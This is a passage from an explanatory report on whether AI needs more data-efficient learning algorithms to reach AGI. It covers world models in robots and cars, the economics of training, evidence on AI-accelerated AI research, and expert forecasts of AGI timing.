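Real machines are a harder test than games because they can't restart after every mistake, and no simulator matches the real world perfectly. Robots have still learned some simple skills. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues used an earlier version of Dreamer to teach a four-legged robot to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator.

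More delicate skills have needed much more practice. Wang and colleagues cite a robot hand that took nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that robots could become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but that training one in the real world to pick up new skills as quickly as a person seemed "very out of reach". The walking robot is an exception, but it learned only one skill, on a laboratory floor.

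Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot videos. People could then steer a simulated robot as it picked up objects or turned over a bowl. This tested only the model's predictions, since no real robot used what the model had learned.

Driving is a less clear test of world models. Waymo and Tesla already train their software in learned simulators, and Waymo's has simulated billions of miles. Even with these world models, their cars needed far more experience than a learner driver gets.

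One explanation is that the network has to be small enough to run on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The human brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. By the Chinchilla formula, a small language model can need far more data than a large one to reach the same performance. If driving works similarly, the network's size could explain a large part of the gap.

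But the limit applies only to the network in the car. A company could train a much larger one in a data center, then train a small one to copy it, as Kim and colleagues did with their language models. If size were the only problem, the large network should be able to learn to drive from roughly as much practice as a person needs, but no one seems to have publicly demonstrated this.

Robots could help settle the question, because a laboratory robot can use a large computer in the next room. If it still needs thousands of attempts to learn a task that a person learns in ten, a small onboard computer can't be the reason.

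### Are these new learning algorithms?

By the definitions used here, reinforcement learning and world models mostly aren't new learning algorithms. Gradient descent trains the world model to predict, the value function to estimate later rewards, and the system to choose better actions. EfficientZero V2 also searches through possible moves without gradient descent, but its network then learns from the search results by gradient descent.

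These methods therefore fit the wide reading of scaling, but not yet the narrow one. Silver and Sutton likewise believe today's technology is a strong enough foundation, "with appropriately chosen algorithms". Systems that learn over their whole lifetime may need further changes to prevent forgetting.

Companies have had little reason to add world models to the training of coding agents, because running a program usually takes less computation than predicting what it would do, and is more accurate. World models should help most where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. For many jobs, a world model would have to predict how customers and colleagues will react over weeks or months, which is much harder than predicting the next few seconds of Minecraft.

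## Could systems that learn inefficiently reach AGI anyway?

None of the remedies so far lets a machine learn as much as a person does from as little data, but AGI may not require that. A company can afford very inefficient training if people use the finished model often enough, and that model might then help find a better learning algorithm.

### When is inefficient training worth the cost?

Every accountant has to learn accounting separately, but a company can train one model and run as many copies as it has chips for. Patel, who thinks people learn far more efficiently than models, accepts this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. It wouldn't be worth having a human programmer read all the public code on GitHub, but a developer can train a model on it and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

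Suppose a company wants to teach a model one more professional skill and hires 300 experts for 500 hours each. The experts would cost about $18 million at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used for experts' time in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI designs experiments. Suppose computation and testing bring the total to $50 million.

In TasteVal, the best model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' attempts. So suppose a one-hour task costs $119 when a person does it and $4 when the model does it. The company then recovers its training cost after this many tasks:

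training cost / (human cost − running cost) = $50 million / ($119 − $4) ≈ 435,000

Someone who works full time does about 2,000 one-hour tasks a year, so 435,000 tasks is about 217 years of work for one person, or one year for 217 people. This table spreads the training cost over one year of work:

| People doing this work full time | Training cost per task at $50 million | Training cost per task if training were 1,000 times cheaper |
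| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $25,000 | $25 |
| 20 | $1,250 | $1.25 |
| 217 | $115 | 12 cents |
| 10,000 | $2.50 | 0.25 cents |
| 1 million | 2.5 cents | 0.0025 cents |

The model saves money when the training cost per task is below $115. If a million people do the work, a learner 1,000 times as efficient would save only another 2.5 cents per task, so the company has little reason to look for one.

### Where does this argument fail?

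Efficiency matters much more for rare tasks. If only 20 people in the world do a certain job, the company would need almost 11 years to recover a training cost of $50 million. A learner that needed only $50,000 of training could pay for itself in 11 weeks by doing one person's job. Common jobs also have rare parts, such as knowing what a particular client likes.

The example treats each skill as separate, so it overstates the cost if Amodei is right that broad training produces general skills.

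Some work also changes faster than companies retrain their models. If the company had to repeat the $50 million of training every three months, the model would have to do the work of about 870 full-time workers for the company to break even. The company can describe some changes in the model's input, such as a new tax rate, but a change in how a whole profession does something is harder to write down.

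In other fields, data is scarce or slow to produce, and money can't fix that. Owning more chips doesn't shorten a five-year drug trial. Engineers working on a new kind of nuclear reactor may see only a few built in their careers. A system that needs thousands of examples to learn is of little use in such fields.

Patel thinks some jobs involve more unfamiliar work than others. Older technology could automate much of what bank tellers and travel agents did because the work was predictable, but software engineers often face problems very unlike anything in the training data. He said he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in mid-2026, largely because AI makes them more useful.

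A system that learns inefficiently could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, but this report's definition also requires the ability to learn a new job about as well as a person does. Spreading the cost of training over many users doesn't give a system that ability, though training itself might if it makes in-context learning good enough.

### Could AI find the better algorithm itself?

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This plan depends on four premises:

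1. AI can do the research, including coming up with the main idea.
2. Researchers can check cheaply whether a new learning method works.
3. Companies have enough computation for the experiments.
4. A much more data-efficient method exists.

People are the best evidence that a more efficient learning method exists. Even if people learn efficiently because of built-in knowledge, objectives or brain wiring, automated researchers could look for those too.

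Computation may be less of an obstacle to research on learning from little data than to other AI research, because the experiments use small datasets. Training a model with a billion parameters for 32 passes over 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 3.2 × 10^9, or about 1.9 × 10^19, operations. An H100 chip doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, would finish in 13 hours. At TasteVal's price of $2.50 an hour, that costs $33, so a million dollars would pay for about 30,000 such experiments.

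Even with 5 trillion parameters, the same experiment would cost only about $170,000. Training a model of that size on 100 trillion tokens would cost about $5 billion. A method that used 960 passes, like the best Slowrun entry, would make the small-data experiments 30 times more expensive, but large companies could still afford many of them.

Researchers can easily check results when the goal is a lower loss on a fixed text, as in the Slowrun, but continual learning is harder to check because they need to know whether a system keeps its skills through months of varied work. Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, and both Gwern and Byrnes expect the methods they have in mind to look unimpressive until late.

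### Can AI do the research?

TasteVal is the most direct public test of whether AI can choose good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight problems on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and training language models. Each model or human expert designed experiments, and the same AI coding agent carried them out on a single H100. Each had up to 40 hours of computing time per problem. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

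Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as that standard. At this efficiency, a model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40 hours. The exact advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so newer models reach good results much sooner. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration.

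Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model look for new ideas by comparing 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature. It found no completely new main component in those submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts' submissions had none either, so these problems may be too small to require invention. TasteVal therefore doesn't show that AI can invent a learning algorithm, but it is only weak evidence that AI can't.

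The models also saw a clear score after each experiment, which a search for a new algorithm might not provide. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts had still seen their scores, and with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. The best experts also measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

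TasteVal gave the models their problems, but someone looking for a new algorithm has to choose which problem to work on. Other tests suggest that AI is worse at this. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The proposals matched people's work in broad direction but were far behind on concrete approaches. But the test would also give a low score to a brilliant idea that nobody else had.

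*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

The 3-SAT algorithm that a Claude model found is better evidence that AI can invent. But a proof can show that such an algorithm works, while researchers usually have to test a learning algorithm by experiment, so an AI that can find the first kind may not be able to find the second.

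### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work inside the company, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 times or three times as fast would not be surprising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main estimate.

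The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but METR found a speedup of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

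METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

This is good evidence that AI helps improve AI, but the index could rise because of better data, more RL or many small fixes, all of which fit the wide reading of scaling. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the progress came from a new way of learning.

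By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

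A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). By this he meant AI that helps build its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists the work as designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. Kavukcuoglu did not say that AI could do all of this without people.

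Both statements can be true. Google's report examined whether research as a whole had become faster, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining the gains in four models that Google released between October 13 and November 18. AI could have caused much of that progress without making overall progress faster, for example if other sources of progress were slowing down. Kavukcuoglu's claim also came without a published measurement, so Google's report is the stronger evidence on speed.

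Neither company has publicly reported that its AI found a learning algorithm to replace gradient descent, or one that learns as efficiently as people do.

### Would automated researchers lack practice data?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in most fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. Reed thinks AI improving itself inside a data center would get better at tests without getting better at real work.

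Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practice. Programmers leave their actual work on the internet, but people who negotiate deals or run companies mostly leave descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on those descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Greater sample efficiency wouldn't help if there were no relevant data.

He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because automated researchers would have no reliable way to check them. Even in programming, he says, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. In business, some of the data doesn't exist until a company offers a product and finds out whether customers want it. AI would therefore have to learn most skills through slow and expensive use in the real world.

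This is a strong argument against expecting expertise in every field soon after AI research is automated, but a weaker one against AGI as defined here. A new manager also has no record of the deals they will negotiate, and learns by doing the job. A system that could learn the job from the same amount of practice would match people, even if it knew nothing about the job when it was deployed.

Reed replies that researchers can't develop a good continual learning algorithm without testing it on a wide range of real problems, which evolution had but an isolated data center would lack. Researchers may need that range for the final version, but they already have software projects, mathematics, games and simulated robots, which might be varied enough to find a method that works elsewhere. A commenter on Reed's post also pointed out that companies will keep using AI in the easier industries, which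 would supply new data.

### What does this mean for forecasts?

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because forecasters define AGI differently and assume different numbers of breakthroughs. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. His latest estimate is a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Sutskever told Patel that a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman was five to 20 years away.

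| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to arrive | Breakthroughs assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, February 2026 | About even odds within one to three years | AI that matches a video editor with six months' experience | Possibly none |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Within two to three years | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | One or two as large as the transformer, by his December 2025 estimate |
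| Legg, November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI" | Not stated with the forecast |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Five to 20 years | AI that learns as well as a person | A better way to generalize |

The forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Legg, who gives the earliest date, sets a modest standard, while Sutskever, who gives the latest, is predicting a system that has to learn like a person. Amodei's example also requires learning on the job, but he thinks a long enough context might provide it.

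Hassabis and Sutskever both expect AGI to need new ideas, but Hassabis's forecast range ends in 2029 and Sutskever's starts in late 2030. Their forecasts therefore depend less on how many ideas are missing than on how soon they expect someone to find them.

A new algorithm could also spread quickly once someone found it, because companies already have the chips, data centers and engineers to scale it up. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only three years after researchers introduced the transformer, and companies now have far more computation. If the new algorithm needed much less data, companies would also spend less time collecting data.

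AI could shorten the search for a new learning algorithm. Suppose the search would take ten years at the 2025 pace of research. At twice that pace, it would take five years. If the pace started at twice the 2025 level and doubled every year, it would take a little over two. But suppose half of the original ten years would be spent waiting for someone to have the right idea, or for slow tests in the real world. If AI doesn't speed up that half, the search will take at least five years, however fast the rest becomes.

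Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, because it assumes that AI's skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in frontier research as it does on small problems with quick, clear scores.

The search for a new learning algorithm could still take decades. Researchers have worked on alternatives to backpropagation for many years without finding one that trains a leading language model, and nobody knows how close the next idea is. If AGI needs a new algorithm, that is a reason to forecast a wider range of arrival dates and put more weight on late ones, but AGI could also arrive early.
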